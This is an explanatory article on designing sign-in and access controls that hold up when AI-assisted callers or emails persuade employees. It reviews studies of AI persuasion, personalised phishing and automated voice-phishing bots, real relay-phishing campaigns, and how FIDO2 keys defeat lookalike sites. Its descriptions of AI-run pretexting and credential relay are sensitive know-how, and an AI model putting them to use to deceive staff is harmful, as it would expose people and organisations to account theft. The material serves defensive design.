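# Designing authentication and authorization to withstand persuasive AI aimed at credential holders

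## What an attacker can get from a person who holds credentials

Authentication means checking that whoever requests access to a computer system is who they claim to be. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated person or program may do. Software does most of both, but in nearly every organisation people can also give access by typing a password into a page, approving a request, registering a colleague's new phone or waiving a rule for someone in a hurry. Attackers have long tricked people into doing these things, which is called social engineering, or voice phishing when it happens by phone. AI systems can now hold these conversations too, and in text they persuade better than expert humans do. It is therefore worth asking which sign-in and access rules still hold after an attacker has convinced the person.

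### A call to an administrator

An invented company has 4,000 staff. Forty are administrators, who can change other people's access and the settings of company systems. Twelve work on the help desk, which resets passwords and replaces lost phones. One afternoon a man phones an administrator and gives the name of a real colleague in IT. He mentions the mail migration that has annoyed everyone since Monday and says her account is one of a handful that did not copy across. He says he can finish the job while she waits if she signs in on the new page. She opens the address he gives her and enters her user name, her password and the six-digit code from her phone. He thanks her and says it has worked.

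The story about the migration is the pretext, invented to make the attacker's request seem normal. The password and the code are her credentials, which she uses to prove who she is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), the sign-in standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a password or a phone an "authenticator". NIST's *Glossary* reserves "credential" for the record that ties an identity to an authenticator, though most people in the trade use the word loosely for both. Authenticators rest on one or more of three factors: something you know, something you have, and something you are. The company asks for two, a password she knows and a phone she has. The code proves that she has the phone only if it reaches the company directly from her, but she typed it into a copy of the company's page.

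The caller's software passed each item she entered on that page to the real site as she entered it, which makes this a relay attack. The real site accepted the password and code and issued the caller a session token, the data that keeps a user signed in from one click to the next. Whoever holds a copy of a token may be able to act as that user without a password or code until the token expires or someone cancels it. The site had wrongly authenticated the caller as her, and its authorization rules, working as the company had configured them, let the session do everything an administrator may do.

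A real call in February 2026 went much the same way. According to the police account in rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Nederland* (2026), a man called customer service at the Dutch telecom company Odido, posing as an IT colleague fixing a problem. He used so much internal terminology that the employee believed him and entered a user name, password and verification code on a copied login page. The caller then said the problem was solved. "You have nothing to worry about," he says in the recording, translated here from the Dutch quoted in Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026). The theft that followed affected about 6.2 million people, according to NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026).

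Antoniuk reports in *Dutch police trace Odido telco cyberattack to suspected local accomplice* that the Odido employee worked in customer service and that the attackers downloaded the records through a customer contact system. An attacker can therefore cause a large loss without persuading an administrator. In *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, Whittaker (2026) lists Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral as victims of similar attacks.

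### Four things a persuaded person can supply

The administrator gave away a secret, which is a piece of information that works for anyone who has it. Passwords, one-time codes, recovery codes and session tokens are all secrets in this sense. NIST's table of threats includes a user who tells a password to a caller posing as a system administrator. Session tokens are less familiar because users never see them and do not think of them as something they could lose. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes callers who posed as IT support, stole Microsoft 365 sessions and then signed in through residential proxies, which make a connection appear to come from an ordinary home.

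She could also have approved a sign-in prompt on her phone or a request for a new role, without disclosing anything. NIST describes "authentication fatigue", in which an attacker triggers prompt after prompt until the user accepts one to make them stop. A caller with a good pretext may need only one prompt, because the user expects it.

A change to the system is often worse, because it outlasts the conversation. The caller might have talked her into registering his security key (a small hardware device that holds a sign-in key) to her account, which NIST lists as "unauthorized binding". She might also have let an outside app read company mail, or run a program on her own machine. *Vishing campaign abuses Microsoft Teams to give attackers a foothold* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who posed as help-desk staff on Microsoft's workplace chat service and used calls to trick employees into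 installing malware. The attacker's key, app or program may keep working even if she changes her password the next morning.

Some people can grant an exception to the rules. For example, a help-desk agent who is supposed to check a caller's identity before replacing a lost phone might skip the check because the caller is at an airport and nearly in tears. The rule still applies to every other caller. NIST calls the replacement of lost authenticators "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms", partly because the cost of call centres pushes organisations towards cheaper and less secure backup methods. It also warns that human help with recovery brings a risk of social engineering. Exceptions are the hardest of the four to find in advance because nobody configured them anywhere.

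One call can involve several of these. An agent who makes an exception may then make a change by enrolling (registering) the caller's phone, which will produce valid codes from then on. It still helps to distinguish them, because a defence against one can be useless against another. If the company gave its administrators keys that produce nothing a person could read out, the call about the mail migration would fail, but the call from the airport would be unaffected.

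### The attacker to plan for

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do, so that a designer can specify which attacks a system should survive. Here we assume a highly capable attacker that can research every target, hold many tailored conversations at once, imitate voices and keep trying for months. The attacker starts outside the company, with no account and no control of any machine. It cannot break the cryptography, so without the private key it cannot produce a signature that a genuine site will accept.

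The evidence for these abilities is uneven, and it is strongest for researching targets. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in cybersecurity, describes agents that collect a target's personal details and recent online behaviour and use them to write phishing emails. The evidence for holding many conversations at once comes from interviews with 145 insiders of Southeast Asian compounds that run romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which reports the interviews, describes small pilots in which one worker used a language model to answer several victims at the same time. The compounds already routinely used synthetic faces and voices, for instance in short video calls to reassure doubtful victims.

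Automated phone calls also work. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) built phone bots from a language model and commercial telephone, speech-recognition and speech-synthesis services. The bots got sensitive information from about half of the study's volunteers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes a later system, ScamAgent, which retains earlier turns of a conversation and splits a malicious goal into smaller steps.

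Persistence over months is more of an extrapolation, because the experiment by Gressel and colleagues lasted only seven days. Their AI agent kept up a text friendship with each of 22 people. It summarised each day's chat for its own later use, delayed its replies to look human and wrote first when the other person went quiet. There is no obvious reason this design would fail in a second week, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

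However, the callers who do the most damage today seem to manage without AI. Whittaker writes that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use it. Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026) reports that police experts found the caller's voice in the Odido case had been neither distorted nor altered with AI. The scam insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for model use. The generous threat model is therefore a bet about the next several years. It is a fairly safe bet because access systems stay in place for a long time, the price of an AI conversation is falling, and a design that withstands an AI caller will also withstand a human one like the man who called Odido.

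NIST says that when users knowingly collude with an attacker, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". A persuasive attacker may well seek such collusion through money, threats or an appeal to conscience, and an accomplice can sign in correctly and then do as the attacker asks. Only authorization can limit the damage in that case, by restricting what one person can do alone.

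### Removing, narrowing or moving a path

A persuasion path is any human decision that can lead to an attacker gaining access. We judge a control by assuming that the person making the decision believes everything the attacker says and does whatever the attacker asks. If nothing that person can do on that path gives the attacker access, the control removes the path. If the attacker can still succeed but has to convince more people or spend more time or effort, the control narrows it. If someone else can now grant the same access, the control moves it.

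The test is demanding because it assumes that the credential holder believes the attacker completely. NIST's definition of phishing resistance is a precedent. A sign-in method qualifies if it keeps secrets from an impostor site "without reliance on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in). A security key that works only with the genuine site meets that standard. It removes this path for the attacker, because even if the administrator fully believes the story about the mail migration, opens the false page and presses the button on her key, the caller receives nothing he can use.

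Training makes it harder for an attacker to persuade a credential holder, but not impossible. The same is true of NIST's remedy for authentication fatigue, which makes the user transfer a secret from one device to the other instead of tapping "approve". This prevents approvals given by accident or out of fatigue, but a caller who has the user's trust can talk her through the transfer. If a company stops its forty administrators from resetting one another's passwords and sends all resets to a help desk of twelve, an attacker can still get a reset by persuading one of the twelve. The change may be worthwhile, because twelve people are easier to equip and supervise, as long as nobody records the risk as removed.

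A defence has to be assessed separately for each attack path. A security key that defeats a false sign-in page, for example, does nothing to stop a help-desk agent from enrolling a new key for a caller. Measures that narrow a path without closing it also vary in how well they work against an automated attacker. Those that rely on wasting the attacker's time lose value as conversations get cheaper. A delay during which the real account holder is warned and can cancel the request keeps about the same value.

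### Forty people and one mistake

Training alone is unlikely to be enough when an attacker can try many credential holders. Suppose the attacker calls all 40 administrators, and each independently has a 5% chance of complying. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. In general, for n people who each comply with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If excellent training cut the 5% to 2%, the chance of at least one success would still be 55%. To bring that chance down to 5%, each administrator would have to comply no more than about once in 780 calls.

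These percentages are illustrative, and measured rates vary widely with the setting. The assumption of independence is more doubtful than the numbers. If all forty employees would react the same way to a given call, the chance of at least one success would be only 5%. Real staff fall somewhere in between, since they share training and warn each other. Warnings can fail, though. In the Odido case, Hart van Nederland reports that the attackers' first call led the company to warn employees about possible fraud, but a second call a day later still succeeded. An attacker who changes the pretext from call to call also makes employees' responses less alike.

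Other departures from the simple calculation favour the attacker. If the 5% is an average over cautious and trusting people, the chance of at least one success is slightly higher than 87%. The attacker can also try again. If each call has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who calls all forty administrators six times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Moving the path changes the result less than one might hope. If an attacker has a 5% chance of persuading each of twelve help-desk agents, the chance that at least one agrees is 46%. The calculation is different when an action needs several people's consent. But when one person's consent is enough, lowering p takes a long time, while the attacker can increase the number of attempts almost at will. Removing the path means the attacker can no longer succeed by getting that consent.

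### Listing the routes

The first step in building or judging a defence is therefore to list every way a human decision can give someone access, including decisions by people the company does not employ. In one of NIST's examples, an attacker convinces a mobile operator to redirect the victim's phone service and so receives the sign-in codes sent by text message, without any mistake by the victim or anyone else at the company.

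It is easiest to work backwards from the access, starting with a list of the records that decide who gets into each important system: accounts, registered keys, roles, app permissions and live sessions. The next step is to identify who can create or alter each record, and who can tell those people to do it. A first pass for the example company might look like this.

| Route | Whose decision | What that person can supply |
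|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with a password and code | Any of 4,000 staff | A secret |
| Sign-in prompt on a phone | Any of 4,000 staff | An approval |
| Outside app that asks to read mail or files | Any of 4,000 staff | A change |
| Replacement of a lost phone or key | Any of 12 help-desk agents | A change, or an exception to the identity check |
| New administrator role | Any of 40 administrators | An approval or a change |
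| Emergency ("break-glass") account with wide powers | Whoever can open the safe | A secret or an exception |
| Remote maintenance by a software supplier | The supplier's engineers and their help desk | Any of the four |
| Transfer of a phone number | The mobile operator's shop and call-centre staff | A change or an exception |
| Recovery of the company's master cloud account | The cloud provider's support staff | A change or an exception |

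Most of the rows will come from written procedures, but these leave out most of the exceptions. To help find those, the company can ask help-desk agents and administrators what they do when the normal process fails and the person asking for help is senior or stuck abroad. It can also match every entry in a year's log of resets, enrolments and new permissions to a row. Any entry that fits no row is a route nobody had listed. The supplier rows are likely to stay incomplete, because the company cannot count the people who answer its suppliers' phones and has to ask each supplier what a caller claiming to be the company could obtain.

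## How often people are deceived, and what AI changes

The 5% chance of success in the forty-administrator calculation was invented. Ideally, the figure would come from an experiment in which a capable AI system called trained staff and tried to persuade them to give it real access. No published experiment seems to do quite that. Researchers have instead measured how far AI can shift opinions, how often people click on phishing emails, and what people think they would do after hearing a recorded scam call. Security companies also publish breach statistics. These results are hard to combine because success means something different in each.

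### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI out-persuades skilled people comes from four experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

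Compared with that control group, the AI systems moved opinions by 13 to 14 points. The human persuaders, most of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000, moved opinions less.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
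| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better from major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past chats. After using it, they made more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. A few individuals did better than the AI's average, but chance would explain the differences.

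For the fourth experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked to one of the canvassers or to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

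In the policy debates, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. For both people and AI systems, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

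This suggests that the channel matters when designing authentication. A phone call limits how fast anyone can communicate, because nobody can take in 294 spoken words in a second. Ordinary speech, at perhaps 150 words a minute, is still several times faster than the slowed-down AI wrote, but a human caller can talk just as fast. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect an AI caller to be far more convincing than a very good human one, though it does give reason to expect that an AI could make many calls at once, each nearly as persuasive as a champion debater's. In email, workplace chat and help-desk tickets, the AI keeps its advantage of producing more text than a person can. A company might reduce that advantage in its support chat by limiting the length and pace of messages, but nobody seems to have tested this on requests for access.

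### Persuading people of something false

A phishing pretext is a lie, so experiments on false claims are closer to the problem. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. A persuader chatted with each quiz taker and had private instructions for each question to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Some persuaders were people who earned a bonus for success, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. Quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful.

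Quiz takers answered 70.2% of questions correctly on their own, 62.4% when a person argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1% when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did. This drop is a better measure of deception than how often quiz takers went along with the wrong answer (45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with human persuaders), because people who took the quiz alone already got about 30% of the questions wrong.

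Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question. Liu and colleagues found that when quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance with Claude later fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. People who had seen through a human persuader became no more resistant. An attacker can get around this resistance by moving to another employee under another name, so the company benefits only if the first person to catch a lie can warn the others quickly.

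More recent models also argue well for falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,996 Americans, arguing for or against a conspiracy theory that each person was unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy, and telling the others to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting one. Neither safeguard helps much against an attacker, who chooses both the model and the instructions.

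### How far this applies to credentials

None of these percentages measures how likely someone is to give away a password. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 13% of people changed sides, and the donation figures are pence out of a pound. Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to a yes-or-no outcome with participants who began by opposing a proposal. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, but they gave up nothing by switching.

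Some differences between these experiments and an attack on a company favour the company, and others favour the attacker. Staff have had training, work under rules and could lose their jobs. But the persuaders in the policy debates were strangers who argued openly for a position, whereas an attacker can pose as a colleague with a routine request. The attacker also needs the victim to believe the story only until they read out the code, so an effect that fades over months is enough. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months.

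Some writers doubt that the laboratory results carry over to ordinary life at all. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that they probably do not, and finds it "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive present systems are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, but finds no evidence that they are persuading people outside studies. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained text chat is hard to reproduce with unpaid participants.

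This objection is strongest for elections, where a persuader has to win the attention of people with no reason to talk to it and keep them convinced until polling day. It is weaker for help desks, whose agents have to answer whoever calls. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the laboratory effects would be as large in attempts to steal credentials, and to look for experiments that used phishing itself.

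### Personalised phishing emails

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment with personalised AI emails, covering the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address. When they found anything, locally run language models summarised it and wrote an email that appeared to come from a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser. Other employees received a generic email, and a senior security researcher wrote to 100 people by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two to write the email.

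Recipients clicked on the link in 10.0% of the AI-personalised emails. The generic emails did much worse, at 3.7% for one that an AI had written and 4.1% for one by a person. The researcher's handmade emails got 24 clicks from 99 deliveries, or 24.2%. With so few emails the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 17% and 34%, but even the bottom of that range is above the AI's result. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other figures, it would be 10.4%.)

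In this experiment, the expert did better than the AI. This may have been because the attack used fairly small open models, or because a single email gives an AI no chance to answer doubts or pile up facts, which is where its advantage lay in the policy debates. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. But each click on a handmade email took about half an hour of an expert's time, while the AI emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click.

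The setting affected the rates in both directions. Staff had received a warning and training material a week before the first email, which probably made them more careful. But the university let the messages through its spam filter, which a real attacker could not count on.

People with the most public information clicked only 6.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those with little and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. This complicates the usual advice to publish less about staff. When the models had more material, they wrote more vaguely and used less of it in the email. Czybik and colleagues still recommend limiting the personal information that anyone can link to an email address. Removing all of it would force an attacker to send generic emails, but their figures give little reason to think that removing some of it would help.

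An older experiment found far higher click rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, came out in June 2026 but reports work from 2024. The researchers divided 101 people into four groups of only about 25 each. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for emails the AI produced with human help. Czybik and colleagues also cite an earlier test of AI-written emails across several organisations in which click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Click rates for the same kind of email can evidently be several times higher in one place than in another, so a company should not rely on a rate from someone else's experiment.

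A click is also only the first step in an attack. At TU Braunschweig the link led to a training page where nobody could enter a password, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have entered one. Some people click out of curiosity and leave when they see a login form.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs. The workers were told what the emails were, and none were actually sent. The emails had four levels of personalization, from a version that mentioned only the workplace to one that also used the reader's name, duties, a colleague and a shared project. With each step up, the odds that a reader would choose to open the link rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled from the least personal version to the most personal. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by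 only 2.4 points out of 100 per step. Wrong or vague details made readers suspicious, as did a request through an unlikely channel. This may be the most useful finding for defenders, because an attacker who knows how a company really works will make fewer such mistakes.

Attackers can often find enough personal material for a phishing email in public posts. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used AI to generate about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people and compared them with 4,000 real phishing messages. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough, and most emails used only one or two true details and invented the rest. Readers in a user study found the AI emails less suspicious than the real ones. The researchers sent none of the emails to the people they were about, so this study too measured how realistic the emails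 seemed rather than how often they would deceive their targets.

### Phone calls

There is less evidence on AI callers. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), 4,100 American adults listened to a recorded scam call or read a transcript of one, and 16.5% said they would or might comply. The rate was 36% for the most effective call, in which a cloned voice played a sister in distress. Calls from supposed customer support at Gmail or MasterCard, which are closer to an attack on a company, were the least effective. The odds of compliance were 5.3 times higher for the sister call than for the MasterCard one, which implies a rate of around 10% for MasterCard.

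These answers could be too low as a guide to real calls, because the listeners were under no pressure and the caller could not respond to them, or too high, because "might comply" includes people who would have hung up. The best synthetic voices scored about as well as human ones. Listeners identified AI voices as artificial about 70% of the time, but they also took most of the human callers for machines, which looks more like general suspicion than an ability to tell the difference. Telling staff to hang up on callers who sound artificial would therefore cut off many real colleagues and still let some AI callers through.

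Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation, not superhuman skill. They estimate that a scam run by a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while one using the best AI voices would earn between $1 and $3. That margin is thin for scams on the general public, but an attacker who wants one administrator's account can afford to spend much more per call.

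*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* tested warnings in 2024 using live calls from an AI bot. The 240 volunteers were split into four groups, with instructions ranging from no warning to a detailed one. Of those with no warning, 77% disclosed sensitive information to the bot, compared with 33% of those given the strongest warning. The volunteers came from an online panel and the technology is two years old, so neither number is a sound basis for a 2026 plan. Still, the strongest warning more than halved the disclosure rate but left it far too high for warnings to be a reliable defense.

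### What breach reports count

Breach reports describe real attacks. The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecom company that pools breach records from many organisations, finds a "human element" in 62% of breaches. That category is much wider than deception and includes plain mistakes, though people often quote the number as a measure of deception. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches and through pretexting in 6%. Verizon also reports that simulated attacks succeed more often by phone than by email.

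Mandiant, the Google business that investigates intrusions, attributes 11% of intrusions to voice phishing and 6% to email phishing in its *M-Trends 2026* report. Voice phishing accounts for 23% of cloud system compromises.

The two companies can both be right because they count different cases. Verizon's figures are shares of breaches from many contributors, while Mandiant's are shares of the intrusions it investigated, mostly for organisations that could pay for outside help. They also classify cases differently. A call that persuades a help-desk agent to reset a password could count as pretexting, as voice phishing or, if investigators find only the sign-in that followed, as the use of a stolen password. Francia and colleagues similarly conclude that industry reports in general cannot show whether phishing is becoming more targeted, because some count complaints and others count confirmed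 breaches.

We also can't calculate a route's success rate from its share of breaches alone. Suppose attackers try route *i* a total of Nᵢ times and succeed with probability pᵢ each time. That route's share of breaches is Nᵢpᵢ divided by the sum of Nⱼpⱼ over all routes. A million emails that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success produce ten breaches on average, and so do a hundred calls that each have a 1 in 10 chance. If those were the only routes, each would account for half of all breaches, even though a call was 10,000 times more likely to succeed than an email. A route's share can also fall only because attackers found more software flaws that year.

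IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study covers only organisations that have already had a breach, so its averages help estimate the size of a loss but not its likelihood.

These reports are also poor evidence of whether AI was involved. The access logs of a company like Odido will show a valid password and code, and the text of an email does not show whether a person or an AI wrote it. Unless someone recorded the call, investigators may have only the victim's memory of the voice. This weakens Tadepalli's argument from silence about persuasion in general, at least for phishing, because AI-run attacks could be common for some time before they appeared in the statistics. For the same reason, the rise of voice phishing does not prove that AI is behind it.

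### What to assume about one person

A designer still needs a number to plan with. A reasonable working range for the chance that one employee complies with one well-prepared attempt seems to be 1% to 25%. The top is about the click rate of the handmade emails at TU Braunschweig. The bottom assumes that 10% click on a personalised email and only one in ten of those hands over a credential, which is a guess. The table below gives the chance that at least one person in the example company complies, if the attacker tries everyone once and their responses are independent. It includes 0.1% as an optimistic case that none of these experiments supports.

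| Chance for each person | 12 help-desk agents | 40 administrators | 4,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 98% |
| 1% | 11% | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 72% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The exact rate hardly matters for the staff as a whole, because even the optimistic case makes at least one success almost certain. If any one of the 4,000 can open a route to something valuable, the company should assume that an attacker will gain that route. The rate does matter for the twelve agents and forty administrators, and lowering it is worth some money. But the company would need good evidence to assume the rate in the 0.1% row. A record without incidents is not enough, since it may only mean that no competent attacker has tried.

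The range is useful for comparing measures that narrow a path. To decide whether a measure removes the path, the designer should still assume that the attacker convinces the person. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the TU Braunschweig experiment, similarly advises organisations to apply their containment measures more rigorously, on the assumption that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

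## Sign-in keys that cannot be used on a false site

If a company must assume that some of its staff will believe a caller, it needs a sign-in method that fails on a false page even when the user does everything the caller asks. Most methods companies have added to the password do not meet that standard.

### Why codes and prompts fail

In a relay attack, the software connects to the victim through the false page and to the real site at the same time, so it can forward her answer to each of the site's requests within seconds.

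| Method | What the user does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Types it | Enters it on the real site |
| Texted code | Reads it from a message and types it | Enters it before it expires |
| App code | Types a code that an app computes from a stored secret and the time | Enters it before it expires |
| Push approval | Taps "approve" on a phone | Signs in with her password, which triggers the prompt, and waits |
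| Push approval with number matching | Types the number on the sign-in page into her phone | Copies the number from his own sign-in onto the false page, or reads it to her |

Number matching prevents accidental approvals, and one-time codes are hard to guess. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the part of its sign-in standard that covers each method, allows at most 100 wrong guesses in a row, which gives someone guessing a six-digit code about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each code also works only once, so a thief who finds it after it has been used gains nothing. But a false site that relays the code to the real one uses it first, while it is still valid. Shortening the code's life would not help much, because forwarding it takes a few seconds, less time than a person needs to type it.

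NIST does not class any of these methods as phishing-resistant, because typing a code "does not bind the authenticator output to the specific session being authenticated". The real site can check that the code is correct, but not whether it arrived over the user's connection or an attacker's.

### A group that makes its living this way

Google tracks one group of relay attackers as UNC6671. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group's hired callers phone employees, often on their personal mobiles, and pose as IT staff. They usually claim that the company is requiring a move to passkeys or updating its sign-in checks. This gives the employee a reason to visit an unfamiliar page and an innocent explanation for any security alert that arrives during the call.

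The page copies the company's single sign-on portal, where one sign-in opens many applications. Its address contains the company's name and often a word such as "passkey". While the employee believes she is completing the set-up, the attackers relay what she enters, register their own device on her account and start copying files. In one case, their script downloaded more than a million files.

By May 2026 the group had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK, mostly under the name BlackFile. That month it announced that it was closing "under this name". *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in August Google linked the same methods to four other names, Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. By then the targets were more concentrated in finance and law. *Hackers hit Wall Street's biggest names with a phone-call scam* (Stanciuc,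 2026) lists the investment firms Blackstone and KKR and the exchange operator CME among them, though nobody had confirmed a breach at any of them.

Google traced 141.65 bitcoin, worth about $10.69 million at the time of payment, to 18 of the group's wallets. SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* dates these payments from January to May. The first demand was usually between $1 million and a little over $3 million, and negotiation often cut it by half to three quarters. In just over half of the cases Google tracked, the final payment averaged $750,000.

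In August, GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* identified at least 83 target organisations from the false addresses that the attackers had prepared. The attackers had targeted 15 of these organisations more than once. A prepared address shows an intention to attack, but many of the attempts may have failed. The report also found $8 million in payments since April, but this overlaps with Google's figure, so adding the two would count some ransoms twice.

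Google is not certain that a single group is behind all five names. Splinter groups or several customers of one phishing service could leave similar traces. IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks saw calls of this kind increase sharply around August, and that healthcare overtook finance as the most common target in September. The callers sometimes returned to an organisation weeks after a failed attempt, so it is realistic to assume that even human attackers may keep trying for months.

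### How a signature is tied to an address

FIDO2 is a pair of standards for signing in with a cryptographic key. WebAuthn, from the World Wide Web Consortium, governs the exchange between the site and the browser, and CTAP governs the one between the browser and the device that holds the key.

The device generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It can sign a message with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

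Suppose the example company's sign-in page is at `login.company.example`. When the administrator registers her security key there, the device creates a new key pair for `company.example` alone. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the company's server, which stores it with her account. If she registers the same device with her bank, it creates an unrelated pair. After registration, a sign-in has five steps.

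1. The server generates a random number, called a challenge, and sends it to her browser with the name `company.example`. NIST requires a challenge of at least 64 bits that never repeats, so an old signature is useless.
2. The browser compares that name with the address of the page it has loaded. It continues only if the page is at `company.example` or a subdomain of it.
3. The browser writes a short record, *C*, which contains the challenge and the address of the page. The page cannot choose what address goes into the record.
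4. The security key finds the private key for `company.example`. It waits for her to touch it and, if the server requires this, to enter a PIN or give a fingerprint. Then it signs.
5. The server checks the result.

The device signs *A* ‖ *H*(*C*), where ‖ means "followed by". The hash function *H* turns the record *C* into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. *A* is the device's own data, which holds a fingerprint of the name `company.example` and flags that show whether the user touched the device and unlocked it. The server accepts the sign-in only if *C* contains the challenge it has just issued and its own address, *A* contains the right fingerprint and flags, and the signature matches the stored public key.

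Now suppose that the man with the story about the mail migration sends her to `login.company-passkey.example`, which he controls.

| Step | True address | Lookalike address |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Challenge | Her browser receives it from the server | The caller's software receives it from the server and forwards it to her browser |
| 2. Name check | The page is under `company.example`, so the browser continues | The page is not under `company.example`, so the browser stops |
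| 3. Record | Contains the challenge and the true address | None |
| 4. Signature | She touches the key and it signs | None, because the request never reaches the key |
| 5. Server's checks | All pass, and she is signed in | Nothing arrives, and the attempt expires |

The sign-in on the lookalike fails at step 2, and changing the request does not help the caller. If his page requests a signature for `company-passkey.example`, the browser will allow it, but the security key has no private key for that name. If he first persuaded her to register her security key with his site, it would sign, but with a private key that has no matching public key on the company's server. The signed record would also contain the wrong address. If he corrected the address, the record's fingerprint would change and the signature would no longer match.

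None of these steps depends on what she believes. Even her PIN would be useless to him, because it only unlocks the device in her hand.

The protection depends on her browser, because the browser records the site's address. Malware on her computer could falsify that record or wait until she has signed in. The protection also depends on the company keeping control of its subdomains. If an attacker took over a forgotten one, a page there would pass the name check at step 2, so the server should accept only records whose address exactly matches one on a short list.

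### Where the private key is kept

A device-bound key stays in the hardware that created it, such as a security key or a protected chip in a laptop. Like a device-bound key, a synced passkey cannot be used on a false site, but a cloud service copies its private key to the user's other devices. Many governments and some companies use smart cards, which hold a private key on a chip and have a different defence against relays.

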